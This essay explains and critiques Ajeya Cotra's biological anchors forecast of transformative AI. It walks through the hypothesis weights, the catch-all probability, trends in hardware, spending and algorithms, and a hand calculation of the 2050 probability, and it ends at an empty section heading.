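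The lifetime hypothesis departs furthest from the default, and Cotra saw two ways it could be true. The model might need only 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, at least a thousand times less than her estimate for a brain, and learn from examples lasting 1 to 10 seconds. She thought this quite unlikely, because it would mean that engineers had far outdone natural selection. Or a brain-sized model might learn from vastly less data than the trends suggest, but she knew of no plausible way to do that within a few years. Some people told her that learning to be a complete human would be different, because a model that mastered the basics in the right order could then learn more efficiently on its own. She gave their judgment some weight but was not convinced. These doubts, together with the evidence from amounts of computation already tried, led her to lower the hypothesis's weight to 5%.

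The 5% weight on the lifetime hypothesis has more measurement behind it than any other. GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, OpenAI's Dota program on 200 lifetimes of play and AlphaStar on 10,000. However, Cotra used this evidence twice. She had already multiplied the computation of a lifetime by 1,000, partly because models need far more experience than a child gets, and that factor covers both GPT-3 and the Dota program. Some further penalty is fair, because none of these models was close to transformative and larger ones need more data. But someone who thought the factor of 1,000 was enough could reasonably have given the hypothesis more than 5%.

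The evolution hypothesis loosens the default in the other direction by allowing for a model much larger than a brain, data that grows faster than in existing models, or a horizon much longer than a year. Its 10% is the gap between 90% and 80%. Cotra offered no separate argument for that figure, and she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other.

Cotra acknowledged that the weights depended on judgment. She thought evidence could narrow the disagreement over whether the amount of computation in the evolution hypothesis, or less, would be enough. She wrote that how to divide the 90% among the hypotheses was more debatable and depended on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

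### Evidence that would change the weights

Filan asked what Cotra could learn within five years that would change her mind about the weights. She pointed to tasks that seem to need a long horizon, such as *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which a good player may need an hour to solve a level and gets no score along the way. If a model learned such a game with much less computation than an hour-long horizon implies, she would put a lot more weight on the short-horizon hypothesis. The longer horizons would look more credible if learning it took about as much computation as that horizon implies.

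Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that the hypothesis based on seconds "is ruled out", because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds, and often hours, without being as capable as humans in general. He relied on measurements by METR, which tests AI systems, of how long a task a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model learns from. A model that learned mostly from short examples but can work for hours is close to the result she said would favour the short-horizon hypothesis.

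When Alexander wrote, METR's measurements showed AI systems close to completing tasks that take a person a full day. This points towards shorter horizons than Cotra's default, but it is not the clean test she had in mind, because developers now also train models on whole tasks, with feedback at the end. They don't publish enough detail for outsiders to work out how much of the ability comes from that training.

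## The probability that all six hypotheses are too low

Cotra's six weights add up to 90%. She assigns the other 10% to the chance that all six hypotheses are too low. Philosophers call this a catch-all because it stands for everything missing from the list.

Cotra meant that none of the hypotheses would work "in any form", even if researchers had all the data and training environments they needed. She thought someone could defend a figure closer to 25%, but did not see how anyone could defend 50% or more, though she said she might be missing some arguments.

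Cotra's weights imply a probability of at least 15% that training a transformative model would take more than 1e41 FLOP, her central estimate of the computation evolution used. That total includes the 10% she assigned to all six hypotheses being too low and 5% from the evolution hypothesis, which also has a weight of 10% and is a wide distribution centred on 1e41 FLOP. She deliberately left half of that distribution above 1e41 FLOP because she expected some machine learning researchers to argue that training would take substantially more computation than all animal brains had performed. She disagreed, but wanted the hypothesis to cover that possibility. She also thought she might have undercounted, because she had ignored whatever came before true neurons, and because simulating the DNA of very simple ancestors might take more computation than simulating their few neurons.

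### Why Cotra kept it small

Cotra's main evidence against all six hypotheses being too low was that machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities with very little computation. She estimated that the nervous systems of our ancestors together performed about 3e24 FLOP every second, so AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP of training corresponds to about a thirtieth of a second of evolution. If researchers always needed as much computation as evolution did to reach a given ability, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which resembled tiny jellyfish. But it plays StarCraft well, and other models recognise objects and control movement, which natural selection spent a very long time improving. Machine learning can therefore be far more efficient than evolution. For all six hypotheses to be too low, researchers would have to lose that whole advantage when they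 attempted a transformative model.

A commenter on the sceptical forecast *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* made a similar point about the computation needed to run a model. The forecast rated biological neurons as vastly more efficient than artificial ones. The commenter argued that, if so, replicating the human visual cortex should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet models already matched people on a range of measurable perceptual tasks.

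The best counterargument is that evolution may have needed relatively little computation to produce seeing and moving. If it needed far more to produce people's ability to learn new skills quickly, success at object recognition is weak evidence about how much computation that ability requires. Even so, researchers' advantage over evolution on the other tasks is so large that they could lose most of it and still need less than 1e41 FLOP.

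Cotra also argued that natural selection wasted computation in ways designers could avoid. The size of an animal population depends on how many individuals its habitat can support, not on how many are needed for an efficient search. Reproduction is also a noisy measure of ability, since a clever animal can die young by accident. Designers could use smaller populations and build environments that test directly for the abilities they want. If these changes cut the computation needed by a factor of 1,000, the evolutionary total would drop to 1e38 FLOP, the median of the long-horizon hypothesis.

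That argument assumes that 1e41 FLOP is normally enough. Evolution produced human intelligence on Earth, but if it had failed, we wouldn't exist to estimate the computation. Perhaps most planets with as much nervous activity never evolve anything more intelligent than fish, in which case a designer who repeats the process should expect to need many attempts. Animals also learned in a world that already existed, whereas designers would have to simulate one. Cotra's definition leaves out that simulation by assuming researchers have the environments they need, but a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive has to include it.

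Cotra's remaining argument was that the catch-all need not be large just because some experts doubt that machine learning can produce transformative AI at all. Most of them had never considered a training run as large as the one in the evolution hypothesis, so their pessimism about ordinary runs is compatible with that hypothesis being right. The run is almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything people could reasonably afford in 2020. It leaves room for a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of the time, trained on far more data than the trends suggest it would need.

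This removes a reason for a large catch-all probability but gives no reason for a small one. If nobody has the experience to predict that a run of 1e41 FLOP would fail, the same inexperience prevents anyone from predicting that it would succeed.

Alexander illustrated the deeper worry with a parable in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of the report on Astral Codex Ten. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so he extrapolates the growth of ocean liners until they are as big as the Moon, and gets 2052. But he doesn't understand rockets, and making ships bigger won't make up for that.

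Unlike size, computation can partly replace understanding. A program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, although this would take far more computation than exists in the world. Some amount of computation would therefore be enough to produce transformative AI even if researchers knew very little, but that amount could be very large, as it is for Go. The catch-all is the probability that it exceeds the evolution hypothesis's estimate. Cotra's arguments make a catch-all of 50% hard to defend, but they give no reason to prefer 10% to 25%.

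### How it enters the yearly curve

Cotra's chart of the combined distribution shows the catch-all as an extra hump, which she called a "dummy distribution", to the right of the six hypotheses. She put it in an arbitrary place because she had no way to estimate how much larger the requirement would be. The hump only keeps the plotting software from scaling up the six hypotheses to total 100%, and it has no effect on the dates.

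To calculate the dates, Cotra assumed that if transformative AI requires more computation than the evolution hypothesis estimates, nobody will develop it this century. She called this "somewhat conservative". The assumption has little effect on the forecast, because even the evolution hypothesis seldom leads to transformative AI before 2100. When Alexander put his own settings into her spreadsheet, the result for that hypothesis was "probably no AI this century". Moving a few percentage points of probability between the evolution hypothesis and the possibility that all six are too low would therefore hardly change the forecast.

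The catch-all sets a ceiling on the forecast:

probability by a given year = (1 − catch-all in that year) × probability by that year if one of the six is right

At Filan's prompting, Cotra tried leaving the catch-all at 10% instead of lowering it to 3% by 2100, and the forecast for that year came out at about 70% instead of about 80%. She was reading rounded values off a chart. The true difference can't be more than seven points, since that is all the catch-all gives up. Both readings fit a probability of roughly 80% by 2100 if one of the six hypotheses is right, which gives the following results for other values:

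| Catch-all | Ceiling on the forecast | Probability by 2100 | Probability the six must reach before the forecast passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 78% | 52% |
| 10% | 90% | 72% | 56% |
| 25% | 75% | 60% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 100% |

Assigning a 25% probability to all six hypotheses being too low delays the median date, and assigning 50% leaves no median date this century. With Cotra's own numbers, this possibility accounts for only about three of the 22 percentage points missing from the forecast in 2100. The rest is the chance that one of the six is right but the computation it requires is still too expensive.

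The probability falls from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100 because Cotra allowed for breakthroughs. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she distinguished steady improvement in algorithms from "breakthrough" progress, which makes training a transformative model "broadly feasible" when it was practically impossible before. Her numbers imply that if all six hypotheses were too low in 2020, there is a 70% chance that a breakthrough will have made training feasible by 2100, or about 1.5% a year at a constant rate.

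Cotra told Filan that the probability starts declining from 10% in 2020, but in a copy of the spreadsheet whose calculation begins in 2025, it is 10% in 2025. If the decline is linear, the two versions never differ by more than half a percentage point.

Cotra's model divides any probability removed from the catch-all among the six hypotheses in proportion to their weights. The medium-horizon hypothesis, whose median is 3e34 FLOP, therefore holds after a third of breakthroughs, and the lifetime hypothesis after only one in eighteen. Even after a breakthrough, the model usually predicts a long wait for cheaper computers.

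This is why breakthroughs have so little effect on the forecast for the early years. If the catch-all declined linearly instead of staying at 10%, it would be 8.6% in 2036, and the forecast of about 20% for that year would rise by roughly a third of a percentage point. Removing all the steady improvement in algorithms would cut that forecast to 12%. Cotra told Filan that the main effect of holding the catch-all at 10% was to make the curve look "bizarrely flat" between 2080 and 2100.

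### No reserve for a cheaper method

Cotra set aside no probability for all six hypotheses being too high. This is reasonable for 2020, because the lifetime distribution already reaches down to amounts of computation that she ruled out because they had already been tried.

However, that reason covers only methods within reach in 2020, and the forecast runs for eighty years. Somebody may invent a method in 2035 that nobody had imagined in 2020 and that needs 1e24 FLOP. Cotra's model lowers the requirement in two ways, and neither allows for such an invention. Steady algorithmic progress halves the requirement every few years, up to a limit of between two and five orders of magnitude, and the limit is smallest for the hypotheses that already need the least compute. As the catch-all declines, probability moves only from "impossible" to the existing six hypotheses.

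Cotra knew she could allow for this by letting the weights change over time. The lifetime hypothesis, for example, might have 5% in 2020 and 50% by 2080, once researchers had worked out how to make it succeed. She told Filan that she would have had to make up the rate of change, which seemed complicated, and that she did not think it was important.

Cotra's reason was that she wanted an amount of computation that would be enough without further discoveries. A reader who gives only a 10% chance that such an amount exists within the biological range will get a forecast that stays near or below 10% all century, and will conclude that AI needs breakthroughs. Cotra thought transformative AI did not need breakthroughs, but that they might bring it sooner, which made her estimate conservative.

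This makes sense if the forecast is a limit on how long transformative AI might take, which is close to how Karnofsky defended it in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. As a best guess, the same curve leans late, because it allows for surprises that raise the compute requirement but not for ones that lower it.

### Yudkowsky's argument from new paradigms

Yudkowsky thought that most surprises would be of the kind Cotra left out. He wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) as an imagined dialogue with earlier forecasters and a character called OpenPhil. He argued that the computation needed to build a powerful AI depends on how much people know about building one. He reasoned that this knowledge only increases, so the requirement must be falling, but that nobody can graph how fast.

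Yudkowsky's main example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but strong AI did not. Yudkowsky was also confident that a skilled enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations per second than a brain. A typical neuron fires imprecisely and at most about 200 times a second, whereas a chip can carry out a billion exact steps in sequence each second.

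Yudkowsky had his OpenPhil character reply that Cotra's model already includes algorithmic progress. He answered that the people who build AGI (artificial general intelligence) would be using a different approach, not a more efficient version of the 2020 one. He then applied the model to the past. If the required computation halves every two to three years, researchers with only the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He thought this was absurd because researchers in 2006 were just learning to train networks of more than a few layers.

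So far, this argument supports more uncertainty in both directions. A new paradigm might need more computation than deep learning, just as deep learning needs more than Moravec had imagined. Alexander considered this a strong response in 2022, because it would have been true for every earlier forecaster. Yudkowsky still expected new paradigms to save computation on balance. He placed the computation needed for training somewhere between that of evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that of childhood, in which an intelligent learner learns as much as it can from its experience. On his view, progress should move training away from evolution and towards childhood, so Cotra's weights should shift towards the hypotheses that require less computation.

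Most of the replies that Astral Codex Ten collected were about whether paradigms arrive independently of computation. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both sides, argued that they mostly depend on it. He said that the computation available for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, and that researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough computation to experiment with. Vanessa Kosoy objected that no sensible increase in computation would let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu replied that every algorithm has a range in which extra computation helps, with steeply diminishing returns above it, and that the main benefit of a new algorithm is a larger range.

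Paul Christiano gave figures from chess, based on the program that won the 1995 world computer championship. Modern algorithms would have let someone win that year with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. Hardware matters more by that measure, but software matters far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because nobody can scale the old programs up that far.

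Experiments in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* support Xu's view. Most of the innovations tested gave small improvements that were the same at every scale and totaled less than tenfold. Innovations whose benefit grows with computation accounted for most of the gains in pre-training efficiency over the past decade.

These replies weaken Yudkowsky's case that a new paradigm would upset the forecast, but they also make the catch-all look too small. If 2020 methods stop benefiting from extra computation below 1e34 FLOP, no amount would be enough for them, just as no amount would bring a 1995 chess program up to the standard of 2015. The catch-all would then be true but would affect the forecast fairly little, because researchers would find better methods as the computation became available. Cotra's two to five years of development time cover part of the time needed to find them.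 To account for the rest, a larger catch-all that shrinks much faster would fit Shulman's and Xu's view better than 10% falling slowly to 3%.

Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that a dramatically new approach was "a distinct possibility", but he thought it strange to expect one confidently by 2040. He argued that deep learning had been the main source of breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and that neural networks had been one of the leading approaches for most of the field's history. If paradigms changed more often before 2012, he thought this was probably because AI was making less progress.

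The record up to 2026 favours Karnofsky. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred. He found two breaks in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra had already taken into account. The length of tasks models could complete began to grow faster around 2024, when developers let models use more computation while answering, but he did not think this change was large enough to count.

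Alexander nevertheless called Yudkowsky's reasoning "basically on the mark", because it did not depend on a new paradigm. Either deep learning would succeed quickly, or people would have decades to invent something better, and in both cases transformative AI would probably come before 2050. Cotra's model includes only the first route. To illustrate how much the second could add, suppose that every year from 2020 there is a 1% chance, independent of the six hypotheses, that someone finds a method cheap enough to use at once. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 would then rise from 20% to 32%, and the probability by 2053, Cotra's median, from 50% to 64%.

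According to Alexander, the forecast's largest error was underestimating the speed of ordinary algorithmic progress within deep learning, so the missing reserve did not make the forecast late. Yudkowsky was right that the forecast was too late, but the route he considered most neglected has not yet contributed anything.

### Why the number is hard to set and to update

Six years of evidence should have changed the 10%, but by how much is hard to say, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony held that an open-minded inquirer should leave room for hypotheses that nobody has proposed, but he recognised that such a catch-all is too unspecific for anyone to calculate what it predicts.

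Cotra's catch-all covers worlds with different implications for AI progress. In one, stochastic gradient descent keeps getting stuck on poor solutions, and progress should soon stall. In another, a transformative model must be vastly larger than a brain, and AI might improve smoothly for decades without becoming transformative. Suppose that AI as capable as today's had a 50% chance of existing by now if one of the six hypotheses is right. The chance under the catch-all could reasonably be put at 5%, which lowers the catch-all's probability from 10% to about 1%, or at 50%, which leaves it at 10%.

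The scheduled decline in the catch-all probability represents breakthroughs that Cotra expected. It would put the catch-all at about 9.5% in 2026 regardless of actual events, so anyone who uses her spreadsheet now has to adjust the probability further by hand to account for those events.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a rule in 2016 for the related case in which someone thinks of a new hypothesis. They gave the catch-all a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all, and the old hypotheses keep the same ratios to each other. This works well for Cotra's forecast when the new hypothesis implies a higher compute requirement than the existing six. If someone proposes a specific reason to expect a requirement of 1e45 FLOP and gives it 4%, the catch-all drops to 6% and the six weights stay as they were.

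The report reserves no probability for unlisted methods that need less compute. If someone proposes a method that needs 1e25 FLOP and gives it 10%, every other weight has to shrink to make room, and the medium-horizon hypothesis falls from 30% to 27%. This contradicts the original weights, which were supposed to cover everything below the evolutionary total. A forecaster who had kept a small reserve for such methods could have taken all or most of the 10% from it.

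Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described a more general version of the problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which dealt with arguments that some catastrophe is extremely unlikely, such as the case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. A probability calculated from an argument is only as good as the argument, so the full probability of an event X has two parts:

P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

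When the calculated probability of an event is tiny, even a small chance that the calculation is flawed can add more to the overall probability than the calculation itself does. Cotra's 10% resembles that chance of a flaw, but it covers only the possibility that all six hypotheses are too low, and she set the probability of transformative AI this century in that case to zero.

Other flaws would matter most for early dates, where the forecast is low, at about 10% by 2031. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the framework is wrong in some unforeseen way. The forecast would rise to 14% if transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2031 in that case, but would fall only to 9% if it had no chance. Cotra told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's because the model might be wrong, so it gives early dates more probability than the published curve does.

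## From the mixture to a probability for each year

To turn her weighted mixture of compute requirements into a probability for each year, Cotra estimated how much computation someone could buy in that year and how far better algorithms would have lowered the requirement by then.

### The calculation

For any year y, the probability that someone can afford to train a transformative model is:

P(y) = Σ wᵢ(y) × Pr[Rᵢ × Aᵢ(y) ≤ D(y) × S(y)]

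The sum runs over the six hypotheses, and i stands for one of them.

- D(y) is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys in year y, and S(y) is the most that anyone will spend on one training run. Their product is the affordable compute.
- Rᵢ is the 2020 compute requirement under hypothesis i. It is a probability distribution, not a single number.
- Aᵢ(y) is the share of the requirement that remains after algorithmic progress up to year y. Three orders of magnitude of progress leave a share of 0.001.
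- wᵢ(y) is the weight of hypothesis i in year y. The six weights add up to 90% in 2020 and 97% in 2100, because the catch-all shrinks.

To forecast 2050, for example, Cotra first estimates how much computation the largest budget that year will buy. For each of the six hypotheses, she lowers the whole distribution by the algorithmic progress expected by 2050, finds the share of it below the amount that budget will buy, and multiplies that share by the hypothesis's weight. The sum of the six results is the forecast for 2050. Cotra assumed that the catch-all adds nothing.

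Repeating this for every year gives a cumulative distribution. The probability never falls from one year to the next, because affordable compute only rises and the compute required for the training run only falls.

Cotra shifted each hypothesis's distribution separately because she expected algorithms to improve more under some hypotheses than others. The mixture therefore changes shape as well as position. For example, the medians of the lifetime and evolution hypotheses are 13 orders of magnitude apart in 2020 but only 10 apart by 2100.

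Only the requirement is uncertain in the formula, while prices, budgets and algorithmic progress are single numbers for each year. A reader of the draft suggested treating algorithmic progress as uncertain too, and Cotra agreed that this would be the proper technique and that the uncertainty should be "pretty wide". This would make little difference for any single year, because the variances of independent uncertainties add. Adding an uncertainty of 1.5 orders of magnitude to a distribution with a standard deviation of 4.5 raises the standard deviation only to about 4.7.

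### What someone could afford

Cotra published her spreadsheet as a template with a start date of 2025. These are its figures for affordable compute:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years |
| Most FLOP per dollar by 2100 | 1e24 |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Time for that spending to double | 2 years |
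| Ceiling on spending | 1% of the GDP of the largest economy |
| Growth of that GDP | 3% a year |

The 2025 price is her 2020 figure of 1e17 FLOP per dollar after two halvings.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collected Cotra's reasons for these numbers to compare them with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Over the previous decade, the price of computation had fallen more slowly than Cotra assumed, halving perhaps every three or four years. But an older, faster trend had lasted much longer and survived several changes of hardware, so she did not want to extend the slower rate across the rest of the century. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from chips designed for deep learning. About half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, would come from moving data around the chip more efficiently, and the rest from doing arithmetic with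 fewer digits.

Cotra thought her price forecast was more likely than any of her other estimates to be "knowably mistaken", meaning that an expert could probably correct it. She had not interviewed any hardware specialists or read the industry's own forecasts. She trusted the numbers up to about 2040 but much less after that, which is a problem because the report's median date for transformative AI is around 2050.

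The spending forecast starts from the roughly $1 million that AlphaStar cost. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 meant doubling the largest budget about every six months, which matched Cotra's understanding of the recent pace. For 2040, she considered how much a technology company could raise. The largest had between $50 billion and somewhat over $100 billion in cash, and market values around ten times as high. She thought such a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project like this, adding $100 billion to $500 billion. Because the project would also have to pay for salaries, data and many smaller experiments, she guessed that it would cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, and settled on $100 billion for the run itself.

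Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, the figure in the template, while Hadshar gives 2.5 and reports that Cotra confirmed how to interpret it. The choice matters in the 2030s. The budget for 2036 is $45 billion with a two-year doubling time and $21 billion with a 2.5-year one.

Whether spending doubles every two years or every 2.5 years makes almost no difference by 2050, because it reaches its ceiling in about 2042 in the first case and about 2047 in the second. Cotra based the ceiling on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's American GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Transformative AI should be worth more than either, so she allowed for a project costing 1% of GDP a year for five years. If the final training run takes a fifth of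 that, it costs 1% of one year's GDP.

### How far the requirement falls

The main evidence for algorithmic progress came from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained six image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019, stopping each when it matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Software for linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation problem, had improved at a similar rate for two decades.

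Cotra expected progress towards a transformative model to be slower than progress on a benchmark such as image recognition, where researchers can measure their progress and work on the task directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so improvements would have to come from work on other tasks and carry over. She also thought that halving the requirement might take progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement. She therefore used longer halving times than the measured one. She said she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

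She also set a limit on the total improvement that differs between hypotheses. Under the lifetime hypothesis, a transformative model needs relatively little computation, so the algorithms of 2020 must already be quite efficient and have little room to improve. If it needs as much as evolution used, those algorithms must be very inefficient and have much more room to improve.

| Hypothesis | Halving time | Largest improvement | Median in 2020 | Median in 2100 | Year the limit is reached |
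|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 orders of magnitude | 1e28 | 1e26 | 2043 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 3 years | 2 | 1e31 | 1e29 | 2040 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 | 3e33 | 3e30 | 2050 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2 years | 3 | 3e34 | 3e31 | 2040 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 2 years | 4 | 1e38 | 1e34 | 2047 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 | 1e41 | 1e36 | 2053 |

In the last column, progress continues at full speed until it reaches the limit and then stops. Cotra's smooth curves slow down as they approach the limit, so they get close to it somewhat later.

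These limits explain the shape of the forecast. In the 2030s, prices, budgets and algorithms are all improving, and together they narrow the gap between the computation required and the amount affordable by a factor of ten about every two and a half years. In the 2060s, algorithms have stopped improving and budgets grow only with GDP, so the same narrowing takes seven or eight years. The computation a dollar buys reaches its maximum of 1e24 FLOP in about 2078. After that, only the 3% annual growth in GDP remains, and a factor of ten would take 78 years. This is why Cotra found the curve so flat at the end of the century when she held the catch-all constant.

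### Working out 2050 by hand

Affordable compute in 2050 takes two steps:

- The price halves ten times in the 25 years after 2025, so a dollar buys 4e17 × 1,024 = 4e20 FLOP.
- The American economy was worth about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3% a year it reaches $51 trillion in 2050, and 1% of that is about $510 billion.

Multiplying them gives 2e32 FLOP.

The next step is to find the share of each hypothesis's distribution that lies below 2e32, which depends on the distribution's width. The calculation here treats each distribution as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 4.5 orders of magnitude, so about two thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 30,000 of the median in either direction. This width reproduces the 10% that the short-horizon distribution lost to truncation, and is close to the five orders of magnitude that Cotra was roughly aiming for. Her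 actual distributions are less regular, and the genome one is narrower.

If the catch-all declines in a straight line from 10% to 3%, it is 7.4% in 2050. The six weights therefore add up to 92.6%, and each is slightly higher than in 2020.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement in 2050 | Chance that 2e32 FLOP is enough | Weight in 2050 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e26 | 92% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
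| Short-horizon neural network | 1e29 | 77% | 20.6% | 15.8% |
| Genome | 3e30 | 66% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3e31 | 57% | 30.9% | 17.7% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 1e34 | 35% | 15.4% | 5.5% |
| Evolution | 3e36 | 18% | 10.3% | 1.8% |
| None of the six | | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Total | | | 100% | 52% |

In the medium-horizon row, for example, three orders of magnitude of progress lower the median from 3e34 to 3e31. The affordable amount, 2e32, is about seven times as large, a difference of 0.84 orders of magnitude. That is 0.19 standard deviations above the median, and 57% of a bell curve lies below that point. Multiplying by the row's weight of 30.9% gives a contribution of 17.7%.

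The short- and medium-horizon hypotheses supply almost two thirds of the total. The training run implied by the lifetime hypothesis is very likely to be affordable by 2050, but that hypothesis has so little weight that it contributes less than the long-horizon hypothesis, whose training run probably won't be affordable by then.

The assumed width of the distributions has little effect on the result, which is 53% with a standard deviation of 4 and 52% with a standard deviation of 5. Wider distributions lower the probability that the requirement is affordable under hypotheses with low requirements and raise it under hypotheses with high ones, and the two changes nearly cancel.

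The total is a little higher than Cotra's result for 2050, which Hadshar gives as about 46%. Cotra cut the low end of the other five distributions, which lowers the total by about one percentage point. The rest of the difference probably comes from her smooth curves for budgets, prices and algorithms, which show less progress by 2050 than the simple version does. Near 2050, a tenfold change in affordable compute shifts the total by about seven percentage points, so a shortfall of less than tenfold would explain the difference.

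The same method gives 80% for 2100, matching the published figure. For 2036 it gives 28%, while Cotra's figure was 18%. Truncation accounts for about two percentage points of the gap, and a spending doubling time of 2.5 years for about two more. Most of the probability for 2036 comes from the lower halves of the distributions, whose shapes depend on details that medians and a common width leave out. The hand calculation is fairly accurate for the middle and end of the century but not for the early years.

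Cotra also used the same budget under all six hypotheses, although her case for large budgets assumes that AI keeps improving and companies keep profiting from it. If the evolution hypothesis is right, the AI of the 2040s might be disappointing for its price, and no company would spend half a trillion dollars on the next model. If spending stopped growing at $10 billion under the evolution and long-horizon hypotheses, their combined contribution to the 2050 probability would fall from about 7 percentage points to between 4 and 5. The effect is modest because Cotra's weights already make these hypotheses minor contributors at that date.

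### The published forecast

The published versions of Cotra's forecast differ by a few years or a few points:

| Where the figures appear | Early date | Middle | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rounded best guess | 18% by 2036 | 50% by 2050 | 80% |
| Alexander's 2022 review | 10% by 2031 | 50% by 2052 | almost 80% |
| Hadshar's run of the spreadsheet | 8% by 2030 | 46% by 2050 | 78% |

These curves are nearly the same. If the probability is 46% in 2050 and rises by one and a half to two points a year, it passes 50% in 2052 or 2053. Astral Codex Ten gives 2052, and a reader who looked up the year in a copy of Cotra's spreadsheet found 2053. Some of the variation comes from changes to the draft. The Alignment Newsletter warned that the numbers were "in flux" and might already be out of date. The template also starts in 2025, whereas Cotra's original calculation starts in 2020. The template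 reproduces her forecast only after a user enters her weights and halving times.

The spreadsheet's 2052 also differs from Cotra's 2050 because 2052 is when a training run becomes affordable, while 2050 is her estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

### From affordable to built

Cotra told Filan that she used affordability as a "proxy" because it was concrete enough to have a median. The real date could be later. She didn't expect a shortage of data to delay researchers, but she was far from certain. Working out any particular plan for building a transformative model in detail also tends to turn up new problems. For example, the model might be unreliable, or the scaling trends might break down. Regulation, a global catastrophe or a loss of interest from investors could stop the research.

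Other things could make transformative AI arrive earlier. Besides the cheaper, specialised systems that Cotra had mentioned to Filan, a single model might transform the economy without a human-like balance of abilities. Cotra's estimate is for a model about as good as people at all tasks, and it could be much cheaper to train one that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The hard limits in her forecasting model also push its dates later, because in reality progress in chips and algorithms would probably slow down instead of stopping.

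Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancel at the median, so she rounded 2052 to 2050. She didn't expect them to cancel in every year. Finding a cheaper route takes research, and there is little time for that in the near future, so she thought the early probabilities were probably too high and the late ones too low. Correcting for this would make the curve steeper. In the discussion under the draft, she said the probability of transformative AI would reach 10% somewhere between 2031 and 2036, while the spreadsheet reaches 10% in 2031.

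Nobody can check whether the effects cancel at the median, because Cotra gave no sizes for the individual effects. Shah disagreed that they do, because he thought that making a model robust, reliable and aligned with its users' intentions would take extra time, and that public opposition might delay its use. For those reasons alone, he would have moved the median from 2052 to 2055 or 2060.

The dates hold only if researchers do the development work, for which Cotra allowed two to five years, while they wait for the computation to become affordable. If they start only once it is affordable, and need five years, the probability of having the model by 2050 is the probability that the computation was affordable by 2045, which is a little under 40% instead of 46%. Companies have strong reasons to start early, so this is closer to the worst case than to the expected one, at least for delays of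 this kind.

Kokotajlo thought the framework could account for other bottlenecks. Someone who believes data is the real obstacle can assign a much higher compute requirement and replace the algorithmic trend with a trend in data collection. This is possible in principle, but the result is no longer a forecast about computation. The forecaster has to estimate how quickly data will improve and then convert that estimate into FLOP, and the biological anchors don't help with either step.

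The probability that the computation is affordable is furthest from the probability that transformative AI is built when people accept the model's arithmetic but reject its premise that one leads to the other. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute used predictions from the 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. They put these into Cotra's model, kept her distribution of compute requirements, and got about a 35% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2070. But when the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%. The question counted transformative AI as having arrived in a year when world GDP exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, which is less dramatic than the growth Cotra had in mind.

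A delay of a few years can't explain a difference that large. Hadshar thought the superforecasters were unlikely to have accepted the model's assumptions, and no other tournament question covered the compute requirement. Someone who puts most of their probability on the catch-all, or who doubts that any single model could transform the economy, can agree with every price and budget in the spreadsheet and still expect no transformative AI by 2070.

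## How much the weights change the forecast

Critics of Cotra's forecast often objected to its stranger hypotheses, such as the evolution one. Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that these matter very little because the highest and lowest hypotheses cancel out. If you keep only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, he wrote, the estimates "barely change". If he is right, the weights, Cotra's most subjective choice, had almost no influence on her result.

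### Do the extremes cancel?

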